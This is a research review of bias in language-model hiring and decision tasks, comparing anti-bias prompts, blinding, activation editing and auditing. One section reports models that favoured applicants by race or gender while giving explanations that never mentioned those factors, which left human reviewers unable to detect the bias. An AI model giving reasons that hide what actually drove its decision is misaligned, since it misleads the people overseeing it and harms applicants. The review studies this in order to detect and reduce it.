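An anti-bias prompt is the easiest remedy to try, because anyone who can write to a model can add one. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) provided some of the best early evidence that such a prompt could work. The researchers, at Anthropic, used a language model to help write 70 scenarios in which someone might ask a model for a decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario described a person in about a paragraph and ended with a yes-or-no question, where "yes" was the better outcome for that person. They then varied the person's age, race and gender, either stating them or hinting at them with a name.

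They measured bias in log-odds, compared with a 60-year-old white man:

discrimination score = log-odds of "yes" for the group − log-odds of "yes" for the 60-year-old white man

With no special instruction, Claude 2.0 tended to favour women and people who weren't white. The researchers then tried instructions that stressed how important it was not to discriminate, sometimes repeating "really", warned that discrimination was illegal, or told the model to ignore the person's demographics. The better instructions lowered the score to about 0.15. At that score, if the model gave the white man an even chance of a "yes", it would give the other person a chance of about 54 per cent.

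An instruction could also close the gap uselessly, for example by making the model say "yes" to everyone. But the decisions still correlated at about 92 per cent with the original ones, so the model was mostly distinguishing between cases as before.

Another 2023 study, by Veldanda and colleagues, also found that prompts were enough to remove race and gender bias, this time with real résumés. Both studies tested models that are now obsolete and gave them little information about the employer.

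### Adding a company to the request

In June 2025, Karvonen and Marks tested whether anti-bias prompts still work when a request looks more like one from a real employer. They took up to 120 real information technology résumés, gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate.

Every request included one of four anti-bias prompts. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, warned against discriminating either for or against disadvantaged groups. The third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements. The fourth was a long statement of principles, including that favouring any group is a bias.

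In the simple setting, the request contained little besides the résumé. In the realistic one, it also included Meta's name as the employer, the job's locations and a long description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the average gaps across the four prompts, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured Black candidates or women.

| Model | Race, simple | Race, with Meta's text | Gender, simple | Gender, with Meta's text |
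|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The racial gaps were small in the simple setting and grew in every model when Meta's text was added. Gender gaps usually grew less. GPT-4o is an exception to the claim that prompts work in simple settings, because it favoured women by 3.8 points even before Meta's text was added.

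The gaps probably grew partly because more candidates were borderline. In the simple setting the models advanced most candidates, so a slight preference could change few decisions. With Meta's text, Mistral advanced only about 40 per cent. The two models that still advanced roughly 80 per cent, Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 27B, had the smallest racial gaps. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's racial gap still grew from about 0.09 to 0.41 in log-odds, which partly adjust for the change in acceptance rates. Employers tend to interview only a minority of applicants, so the setting with more rejections is the more useful guide.

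#### Did the wording of the prompt matter?

No prompt worked best for every model. In the Meta setting, the short legal reminder gave GPT-4o its smallest racial gap under any prompt, 1.3 points, but gave Claude its largest, 11.3 points. Averaged over all seven models, the gap ranged from 6.4 points with the prompt from Tamkin and colleagues to 8.4 with the long statement of principles. Each combination of model and prompt had fewer than 250 comparisons, so some of this variation is chance. Still, the models favoured disadvantaged groups even with the two prompts that explicitly warned against it, and the longest and most careful prompt did no better than a two-sentence reminder.

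#### Was it the diversity language?

Meta's careers page included passages about people from all backgrounds and the need for many different voices, which might have prompted the models to favour minority candidates. To check, Karvonen and Marks deleted the section containing these passages and tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash again. The gaps stayed about the same size. The three models also favoured Black and female candidates for a job in Texas at Palantir, a software company, but Palantir's text also contained diversity language.

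This makes the diversity language an unlikely cause, but it doesn't identify the real one. Testing an equally long text about something irrelevant, such as the company's products, would have helped show whether the content of the culture description mattered or only the extra length.

More importantly, Karvonen and Marks report no results without an anti-bias prompt. Their experiment therefore shows that bias can persist despite the prompt, but not how much the prompt changed it. The gaps might have been twice as large without it, or the prompt might have added to the preference for Black and female candidates by bringing up race and gender. The gaps in the simple setting may also have been just as small without the prompts.

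### Reasoning helped until the job became selective

Karvonen and Marks also asked the models to write one or two sentences of reasoning before answering. They then added to the prompt that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants, and that the model should accept only those in roughly the top 10 per cent. The table shows the racial gap with Meta's text, in points favouring Black candidates, and the share of all candidates that the model advanced.

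| Model | Answer only | Reasoning first | Reasoning and selective rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 (49% advanced) | 0.1 (87%) | 7.4 (47%) |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 (59%) | 3.8 (80%) | 4.6 (20%) |
| Claude | 8.9 (68%) | 2.4 (84%) | 7.8 (62%) |

The first figure in the Claude row isn't directly comparable with the others, because it is for Claude 4 Sonnet and they are for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers switched models because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the selective rule.

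Karvonen and Marks conclude that reasoning eliminated the bias and that the selective rule brought it back. That is a fair description of Gemini, but GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by 2.7 to 5.4 points, depending on the prompt. GPT-4o also advanced many more candidates when it reasoned, which left less room for a gap. In log-odds, its racial gap was about 0.27 without reasoning, 0.24 with it and 0.29 with the selective rule. The prompts changed how many candidates were close enough to the cutoff for GPT-4o's racial preference to affect the decision, but hardly changed the preference itself.

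A gap of a few percentage points also matters more when few candidates advance. With the selective rule and the prompt about hidden assumptions, GPT-4o advanced 12.6 per cent of Black candidates and 6.3 per cent of white ones, so a Black candidate was twice as likely to get an interview as a white candidate with the same résumé.

The models didn't follow the selective rule closely either. It called for advancing roughly 10 per cent of candidates, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet advanced about 62 per cent and Gemini about 47 per cent. Some error was inevitable, because a model that sees one résumé at a time can't tell who is in the top tenth of a pool. But if a clear numerical limit has only a partial effect, it isn't surprising that an instruction to be fair does too.

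### Explanations that leave out race and gender

An employer may not be able to catch the remaining bias by reading the model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks looked for any sign of race or gender in the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-4o, in settings where the decisions were significantly biased. They searched for keywords and had GPT-4o review the text, but neither method found any mention of race or gender.

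They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning switched on, since training a model to reason may make its written reasoning more honest. They relaxed the selective rule to allow 20 interviews, so that the model would accept more people. Claude advanced Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name and pronouns, and the written reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

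In one of these cases, the candidate had about 20 years' experience in military IT and a degree in electrical engineering. Claude offered an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, judging the skills transferable even though all the experience was in government and the résumé was poorly presented. It rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker, citing the government experience and outdated presentation. Claude mentioned the same strengths and weaknesses both times, and only the weight it gave the weaknesses differed. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would have found nothing wrong with it.

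Some of the 63 changes were probably random, so the reasoning in any one case might accurately describe how the model decided. But randomness can't explain the overall gap. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is a better guide to how a model decided on hard problems, where the model needs it to reach the answer. Judging a résumé is easy enough that a model can reach a verdict first and find plausible reasons afterwards.

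The anti-bias prompts might also be part of why the explanations didn't mention race. Telling a model that race must not influence its decision could make it leave race out of its explanation, whether or not race influenced the decision. This is a guess, because there was no run without the prompts.

A partial replication found that models do sometimes mention race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used Karvonen and Marks's résumé data with seven models, most of them from 2025. One model proposed factors that might affect a decision, such as gender or fluency in Spanish, and wrote two versions of each application to test them. The researchers called a bias "unverbalized" if it was statistically significant and the model making the decisions cited the factor in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where its decision changed.

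All seven models had at least one unverbalized bias in favour of women or Black candidates, with gaps of about 3 to 5 points. But in some versions of the test, several models cited gender or race too often for a bias to count as unverbalized. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, had no unverbalized gender bias because it exceeded the 30 per cent limit on citing gender in the tests where gender mattered. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a statement that gender was "not a factor" as citing it, so a model could cite gender by denying that it mattered, even when it changed the decision.

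A reviewer who relies on stated reasons can therefore catch a model that openly favours a group, but can't conclude that a model is unbiased because its reasons show no favouritism. This matters for any employer that relies on a person to read the model's explanation before approving its recommendation.

### Tests that compare results with and without the instruction

Several 2026 studies include the comparison that Karvonen and Marks left out. The closest to ordinary hiring is *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), in which five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 60 Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers then told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name.

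When the models were told not to discriminate, the gap fell only to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be due to chance, and women kept a significant advantage in all five models. The instruction may have reduced the gap, since plausible effects range from a slight increase to a reduction of about 0.07 points, or roughly two-fifths, but the result rules out that it eliminated the bias. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, so another might have worked better.

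*EQUITRIAGE* tested several remedies in emergency triage, including an anti-bias prompt, and concluded that how well they worked depended on the model. Telling the models to reason step by step made four of the five change their urgency ratings more often when the patient's gender changed, and reduced all five models' agreement with human staff. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash in Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, so it isn't a dependable remedy either.

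Anti-bias prompts worked better in two other studies, though the tasks were less like hiring. *RupeeBias* (2026), which tested economic guidance for people in India, added one sentence asking for a fair and unbiased response. This reduced demographic gaps in salary estimates for many models, but increased them for GLM 5.1, including when users wrote in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) tested 12 combinations of models and prompts in recommendation systems. Instructions to avoid bias improved fairness overall, but some recommendations then favoured one group too much, for example by offering news about women's empowerment.

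From these results, it seems that an anti-bias prompt usually reduces a model's bias, but nobody can predict from the wording by how much. For some models, the prompt has no effect or increases the bias.

### Is the bias as fragile as it seems?

Karvonen and Marks describe bias that appears and disappears with small changes to the request, but other audits found it much more stable. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* summarises later work by Gaebler's team, which extended their test of teaching applications to 11 models. As in the earlier test, the slight preference for women and minority candidates persisted when the prompt and the setting changed.

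These findings may be compatible because the studies measured bias differently. The Wharton audit used ratings, while Karvonen and Marks used yes-or-no decisions, where a slight preference changes the result only for candidates near the cutoff. A constant preference could therefore look stable in ratings and erratic in decisions, as GPT-4o's log-odds suggest. However, stable bias doesn't support using anti-bias prompts, because if rewording a request has little effect, adding a sentence about fairness may have little effect too.

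Tests of newer models challenge Karvonen and Marks's results more strongly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found no overall gap by race or gender in GPT-5.4-mini, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in five models from 2026. A prompt may have little bias to remove in such models. But Karvonen and Marks also found small racial gaps in their simple setting, and larger ones appeared only when they added a company description. Neither of the newer tests combined full résumés with a company's culture text and a strict limit on interviews, so they can't show whether those conditions would also produce larger gaps in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured women in the Japanese test, both with and without the instruction, so we shouldn't assume that newer models are unbiased.

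The direction of the bias is also less predictable than Karvonen and Marks's results suggest. Every clear gap they found favoured Black candidates or women. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. Much of this gap came from wording, because the researchers described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When both versions used the same words, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior HR expert.

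In that last result, changing the role altered the size of the gap even though the change had nothing to do with gender, so other prompt changes might do the same. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, the change of role widened the gap for some models and narrowed it for others. Telling a model to be stricter with women to counter a known preference for them would also be risky, since the same model might already be offering them less money.

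### What an anti-bias prompt is good for

An anti-bias prompt costs almost nothing and will probably do some good, so an employer has little reason to leave it out if a test shows that it doesn't backfire. The test has to use the employer's actual request in full, including the company description, selection rule and answer format. It should also include a run without the anti-bias prompt, to show whether the prompt made a difference. A result for one model can't be assumed to hold for its successor, or for the same model after someone rewrites the job description.

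More specific wording may help in some tasks. When models write code, naming the attributes to leave out has worked much better than a general appeal to fairness. This may be because a program can omit race as an input, whereas a model reading a résumé still processes the name even when told to ignore it. The Japanese instruction was very specific but had little effect, while deleting the names removed nearly all of women's advantage. Karvonen and Marks also got much smaller gaps by editing the models' activations than with any of their four prompts.

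## Does hiding or erasing race and gender work better?

In direct comparisons, hiding race and gender from a model, or erasing them inside it, has usually brought judgements closer to equal treatment than instructions have. But an application without a name can still reveal the applicant's race or gender through a college, a hobby or a choice of words, and erasing them inside a model requires access to its internal workings.

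### Can a model act as if it didn't know?

To follow an instruction to ignore race, a model must work out what it would have decided without knowing the person's race. People are bad at this kind of reasoning. For example, once they know how something turned out, they misjudge what they would have predicted, even when researchers tell them to avoid the mistake. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested whether chat models do better.

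They used 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' yes-or-no scenarios, about decisions such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each scenario had eight versions that stated the person's race and gender, one for each combination of four races and two genders, which made 520 prompts. A ninth, blind version left out race and gender and called the person "they". The models were GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

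The researchers rewrote the scenarios from templates because 91 per cent of the original groups of prompts that should have differed only in race also differed in other ways, such as spelling mistakes or a kinder description. Some of the bias that Tamkin and colleagues measured in 2023 may therefore have come from these other differences.

Christian and Mazor measured the answers in logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. When "yes" and "no" are the only options, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" equals the log-odds of "yes", the measure used in some of the hiring tests. A large shift in logits doesn't always change the decision. A shift of 3.85 logits would turn an even chance of "yes" into 98 per cent, but 99.5 per cent into only 99.99 per cent.

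The table shows how far, on average, each model's answers were from its own answers to the blind versions, in either direction.

| Request | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No anti-bias instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Judge only this redacted copy | 7.25 | 3.81 |

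Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. Asking the model directly what it would have decided did worst. For the last row, the researchers put a redacted copy of the scenario into the conversation as if the model had written it, then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original. Both models still gave answers that differed from their blind ones.

The gaps between groups mostly shrank, though. With no instruction, both models favoured Black people and Qwen also favoured women. The first three instructions reduced these preferences overall, although both models still favoured Black people and Qwen still favoured women when told to ignore gender. With the redacted copy, race and gender no longer had a significant effect overall.

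These results are compatible because an instruction can move the answers for all applicants in the same direction. Suppose a model's blind answer is 0 logits, and it gives +1 for a Black applicant and −1 for a white one. If an instruction moves both to +5, the gap disappears, but both answers are now five logits more lenient than the blind one. Something like this happened in the experiment, where telling the models to ignore race and gender made both answer "yes" more readily than they did when blind.

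An employer who sends every application with the same instruction should therefore worry more about the gap than the distance. The added words may also cause some of the distance. Adding the same instruction to the blind scenarios would show how much.

But in some cases, which the averages don't show, the instruction replaced one bias with a larger one in the opposite direction. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men of all four races, by 0.67 logits on average. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race or gender, it favoured women by 1.95. Qwen had slightly favoured women in the same scenario, but favoured men by 1.19 when instructed not to discriminate.

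### Asking a blinded copy

Unlike a person, a chat model can start a fresh conversation with an exact copy of itself that has no information about the applicant's race or gender. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for this. The model writes a prompt, the tool sends it to the copy, and the model reads the reply before answering.

How often the models used the tool depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 queried its copy in 24 per cent of cases and Qwen in 30 per cent. When asked what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, GPT-4.1 did so in 35 per cent of cases and Qwen in 8 per cent. Both models almost never queried their copies when told not to discriminate.

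The models often did a poor job of redacting the prompts they sent. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but when told to ignore them, it left in a pronoun such as "she" in 33 per cent of its queries. Qwen did so in 78 per cent, and sometimes stated race or gender outright. Sometimes a model left out the question.

To test what a good redaction could achieve, the researchers gave the models the copy's answer to a correctly blinded scenario. Both models overwhelmingly followed that answer. Their own answers were closer to the blind ones than when they had no instruction, and neither model significantly favoured any race or gender.

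The models sometimes overrode the copy. A separate test used 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates, in which the bias was towards the user's side. GPT-4.1 followed its copy 79 per cent of the time overall, 83 per cent when the copy sided with the user and 76 per cent when it sided with the other person. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased. A simpler explanation is that the prompt still contained the user's identity, which continued to influence the answer.

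Either way, an employer doesn't need to let the first model decide, because screening software can remove the names itself, send only the blinded version and use that answer. Self-querying is more useful in open conversation, where nobody knows in advance which details to hide. Each use takes an extra request, but it leaves a record of what the copy received, so a reviewer can check for missed details such as the word "she".

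### What blinding leaves behind

In these scenarios, removing race and gender meant deleting two stated labels and changing the pronouns. A real application contains many other cues.

The wording of a CV can also reveal gender. In the salary test by Keita and colleagues, hiding only the name, title and pronouns would have removed roughly a third to three fifths of the gap between men and women, in the cases where those details had a detectable effect. Gendered descriptions accounted for the rest. The researchers had inserted those descriptions themselves, so the share on real CVs could be quite different. But the PNAS study found that CVs written by chat models contain gendered wording too.

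A college can also suggest a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés, saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network for people in technology. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. Race may not explain the whole difference, because a college also suggests prestige and region, which the researchers tried to match, and Morehouse admits only men.

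Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, ran the largest test of what anonymised résumés reveal. They wrote a résumé without a name for each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One version might list Mandarin, a robotics club and building computers, while another might list Tamil and classical Indian dance.

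The tested models could easily tell who the candidate was meant to be. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's F1 scores as the researchers restored the details one kind at a time. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses members of a group or wrongly includes others.

| Details in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
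| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A single line about languages revealed the candidate's ethnicity, but it took several weak clues together to reveal gender. Human volunteers who saw all four details did about as well as the model.

These details also affected the outcome. Eighteen models either compared each version with the original résumé or scored it from 1 to 100. On average, versions from the best-treated group won their comparison or tied for the top score 6 to 7 percentage points more often than those from the worst-treated group. Chinese men most often came first, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to come last. When the models gave scores, men did better than women in all four ethnic groups. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict slightly increased the average gap,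 though the effect varied between models.

Most of the name tests found the opposite, a preference for women. If names tend to help women while hobbies and wording tend to help men, hiding only the names could turn a small advantage for women into a small disadvantage. Nobody has shown this reversal in a single model on a single set of résumés, and the Singapore result might not hold elsewhere. But the possibility is a good reason to repeat a bias test after blinding.

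### How much do real documents reveal?

The Singapore résumés probably make the guess look easier than it is, because Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), Alexander, Pal and colleagues used 8,992 real letters recommending doctors for an American anaesthesia training programme. They replaced the applicants' names with placeholders and changed every male word, such as "he" or "brother", to its female equivalent. They then trained three language models to guess each applicant's gender.

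With the pronouns left in, the guesses were almost perfect. Without them, the best model was right about 63 per cent of the time. Always guessing "man" would have been right more often, because 69 per cent of the letters were about men. A fairer measure is the average of the F1 scores for men and women, which would be about 0.5 for random guesses. The best model scored 0.577, so the letters still contained some information about gender, but not much.

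The models were small or old, and a current chat model might do better, but the contrast with the Singapore résumés is large. How much evidence of race or gender remains after blinding seems to depend heavily on the document, and a list of hobbies may reveal more than a page of praise.

A model that can guess an applicant's gender won't necessarily use that guess when judging them. Alexander and colleagues had no data on who got a place, so their study doesn't show whether the remaining clues to gender affected anyone's chances.

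### When the cue is also a qualification

Stricter blinding would also remove the subtler clues, but some of those clues are things an employer ought to know. Alexander and colleagues masked the nouns, verbs and adjectives that best distinguished letters about men from letters about women. The best model's score for guessing the applicant's gender fell only from 0.577 to 0.55. Llama 2's fell to 0.408, the score for calling every applicant a man, so the model had probably stopped distinguishing between letters.

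The words that hinted at gender included "military" and "combat" for men and "humanitarian" and "children" for women. In a letter about a doctor, these words may describe years of relevant work. "Leadership" also made a guess of "man" more likely, and deleting it would hide a quality that many employers look for. Alexander and colleagues warn that neutralising every such cue would hide applicants' strengths and important experiences, and they doubt that a purely technical solution is possible.

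The same problem affects the Singapore résumés. A robotics club may indicate technical interest, in which case a model that rewards it isn't simply favouring men. Tan and colleagues offer two replies. First, the groups ranked in a similar order whether the occupation was mostly male, mostly female or mixed. Second, when only the stated language changed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested, although none of the advertisements required a language. But Mandarin could be useful to an employer in Singapore even if the advertisement doesn't mention it, which weakens the second reply.

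Blinding is easiest to justify for names and pronouns, since neither is ever a qualification. For colleges, languages and volunteering, someone has to decide for each job whether the detail is relevant, and that decision can't be left to a model alone.

### Erasing race and gender inside the model

Activation editing changes how the model processes the application without changing the application itself. In each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving an activation along that direction makes the concept stronger or weaker. Karvonen and Marks looked for the directions that correspond to race and gender and removed the variation in activations along them.

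To find the race direction in one layer, they gave the model short invented scenarios about people from two groups and averaged the activations for each group. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that highly variable numbers didn't dominate. They then scaled the result to a length of 1 and called it u.

The projection of an activation v onto u, written v·u, measures how far v lies along that direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' average activations, the neutral point is halfway between their projections:

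b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

Whenever the model runs, the edit replaces every activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the two groups' averages have projections of 3 and −1 onto u, so the midpoint b is 1. For an activation with a projection of 3, v·u − b is 2, so the edit subtracts 2u and the projection becomes 1. For one with a projection of −1, v·u − b is −2, so the edit adds 2u and the projection also becomes 1. The next layer receives the same value along u for both candidates, and the rest of each activation is unchanged.

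Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer. In early trials, a cruder edit that set the projection to 0 instead of the midpoint worked for two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In the example, 0 is closer to one group's average than to the other's, whereas the midpoint is equally far from both.

The edit removes all variation along u, including variation unrelated to race. If that direction also represents something useful, such as a place or a writing style, the model loses part of that information as well.

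### What the editing achieved

The researchers edited four open models and repeated the hiring tests with Meta's company description, which had produced racial gaps of up to 11.6 points. After the edits, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edited models still received the anti-bias prompts, so the result shows only what editing added to the prompts.

The edit also worked in conditions unlike the scenarios it was based on. It reduced the gaps to similar levels for a different company, General Motors, with a rule to accept only the top tenth of candidates. It also worked in the college test, although the race direction came from scenarios that signalled race through names rather than colleges. Blinding could have achieved the same result only by deleting the college. The edit's success in this test is also the best evidence that the models had been responding to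 race there, and not just to the colleges' prestige.

The edit's side effects varied by model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the share of candidates each model advanced in the realistic hiring setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Advanced before | Advanced after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
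| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of knowledge ranged from 0.1 points for Mistral to 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the share of candidates advanced mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Before the edit, its gaps were 10.3 points by race and 2.6 by gender, so raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would have added only about 6 points. The edit seems to have made this model more likely to advance candidates from every group. An employer would have to check, and perhaps reset, how selective an edited model is.

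MMLU doesn't test whether a model can pick good candidates, so the study doesn't show whether the edited models chose as well as before. It also tested only yes-or-no decisions about information technology jobs, so an edited model might still write warmer references for one group than another.

#### Are the directions really the cause?

A direction might accompany a bias without causing it. Xu, Li and colleagues tested this in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), using models that score answers from 1 to 10. They added misleading cues to the answers, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and found a direction for each kind of cue.

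For three kinds of cue, subtracting the direction returned the scores almost to normal, and adding it to an answer without the cue changed the score as if the cue were there. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. This is strong evidence that such directions can control a judgement, though the model may also arrive at the same biased score in other ways.

One of the cues described the author's social identity, for example as an extremist, but none concerned race or gender. Xu and colleagues also present the edits as a way to study causes, not as a remedy. Their results do suggest that each edit has limited reach, because the direction for one cue was less than half as effective when they used it for another. So removing race and gender would probably leave a preference for prestigious universities largely intact.

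### An earlier edit that didn't transfer

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success. They asked two very small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, to admit or reject invented university applicants. Each profile gave the applicant's name, grade average, number of clubs and number of strong references. They also ran a similar hiring task.

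They looked for a set of directions, a "race subspace", rather than a single direction. They trained it so that swapping this part of the activations between two applicants would have the same effect as swapping their names. For Gemma, the swap gave the same decision as changing the names up to 85 per cent of the time. They then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across four races.

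| Gemma's admission rate | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| After | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |

In Gemma, the edit reduced measured bias by 57 per cent for admissions and, with a subspace trained on hiring, by 38 per cent for hiring. But it overcorrected in admissions, turning a 12-point lead in admission rate for white applicants over Black applicants into a 5-point deficit. Anti-bias prompts did much worse, either increasing Gemma's bias or making it reject nearly everyone. In Llama, the edit reduced bias by 32 per cent for admissions and failed for hiring.

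The admissions subspace also reduced Gemma's bias in hiring. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list instead of sentences, the edit cut the average admission rate from about 41 to 4 per cent. The bias score fell too, but only because the model admitted almost no one. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the edit did little better than replacing all of the layer's activations with an average, so its success in that case may not have depended on the subspace.

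Karvonen and Marks knew of this problem and took their directions from invented scenarios to test whether they would transfer to real résumés. The directions did transfer, and several differences from Nguyen and Tan's study could explain why. Karvonen and Marks used models about 4 to 13 times as large, and they changed one direction each for race and gender, at every token. Nguyen and Tan changed a subspace of 500 directions out of 2,048 in Gemma, at the final token before the model answers. An edit that large could easily disturb the answer itself, since deleting 500 random directions made Gemma reject everyone.

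### Who could use it?

Blinding works with any model, but editing requires access to the model's activations. Anyone with suitable hardware can edit an open model, but a company that pays to use Claude or GPT would need the developer to do it. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but could not edit them.

Their edit also covers only Black and white candidates and men and women. A midpoint between two groups doesn't show where Asian or Hispanic candidates lie, and one direction may not be enough to represent several races. The researchers suggest editing a subspace in such cases, which would bring back the risks that Nguyen and Tan ran into. They didn't test age, disability or non-binary gender.

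Making a model less aware of race may also weaken its safeguards. Sun, Mao and colleagues reduced bias in Llama 3 by making it more aware of race, apparently because its safeguards worked only when it recognised the subject. If that explanation is right, a model edited to be less aware of race might screen CVs more fairly but be less likely to object when a manager asks for something openly racist. Giving the edited models a standard test of explicit bias would show whether this happens.

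The evidence that editing works with real résumés comes from one study of four models, all released by early 2025. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, November 2026) applies a related method to TabPFN, which makes predictions from rows of a table. The paper reports fairer predictions on several tasks, but TabPFN isn't a chat model and doesn't read applications.

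Their method does address a weakness of the name swap. They flipped a person's recorded race or sex and had a small chat model rewrite the rest of the record as it might have been if the person had belonged to the other group. In the earlier licence example, this could mean giving an applicant the licence they could have afforded as a member of that group. Editing could then be used to pursue the stricter counterfactual standard of fairness, but the result would depend on how well the chat model predicts what race and sex affect.

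### Training the bias out

A developer can also train a model further so that it needs no edit when it runs. One way is to penalise the model during training whenever its output changes with race or gender. Anderson and colleagues describe an example by Dong and Quan, who trained a model for tabular data to minimise

total loss = prediction loss + λ × fairness penalty

The penalty grows when changing the sensitive attribute changes how much weight the model gives to the other facts. The developer sets λ according to how much accuracy they will trade for fairness. Dong and Quan reported strong fairness with little loss of performance on bank fraud and insurance data. Anderson and colleagues object that this kind of training corrects one model for one task, whereas an edit could serve many tasks.

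The closest equivalent for chat models is Demir and colleagues' training of Qwen3-4B, which worked on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions but not in free text. It would therefore be more useful to an employer who wants a yes-or-no answer than to a school that wants even-handed written feedback.

*FairSteer*, which Anderson and colleagues also describe, trains a small classifier to recognise activations that tend to accompany biased answers, and edits the model only when the classifier detects them. This should change ordinary answers less than an edit that is always on. But the classifier may miss a slightly low score for one applicant, because the activations behind it may look as normal as the score itself. It can also only catch the kinds of bias in its training examples.

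## How should a system in use be checked?

An organisation should run paired tests before launch, then keep comparing outcomes for real applicants from different groups, separately for each position. Laboratory tests use invented applicants and fixed prompts, and usually involve only one model. They can't show who will apply, how people will word their requests, what happens when many employers rely on the same tool, or whether a system's past decisions will affect its new ones.

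### Four million real applications

The best evidence on real applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

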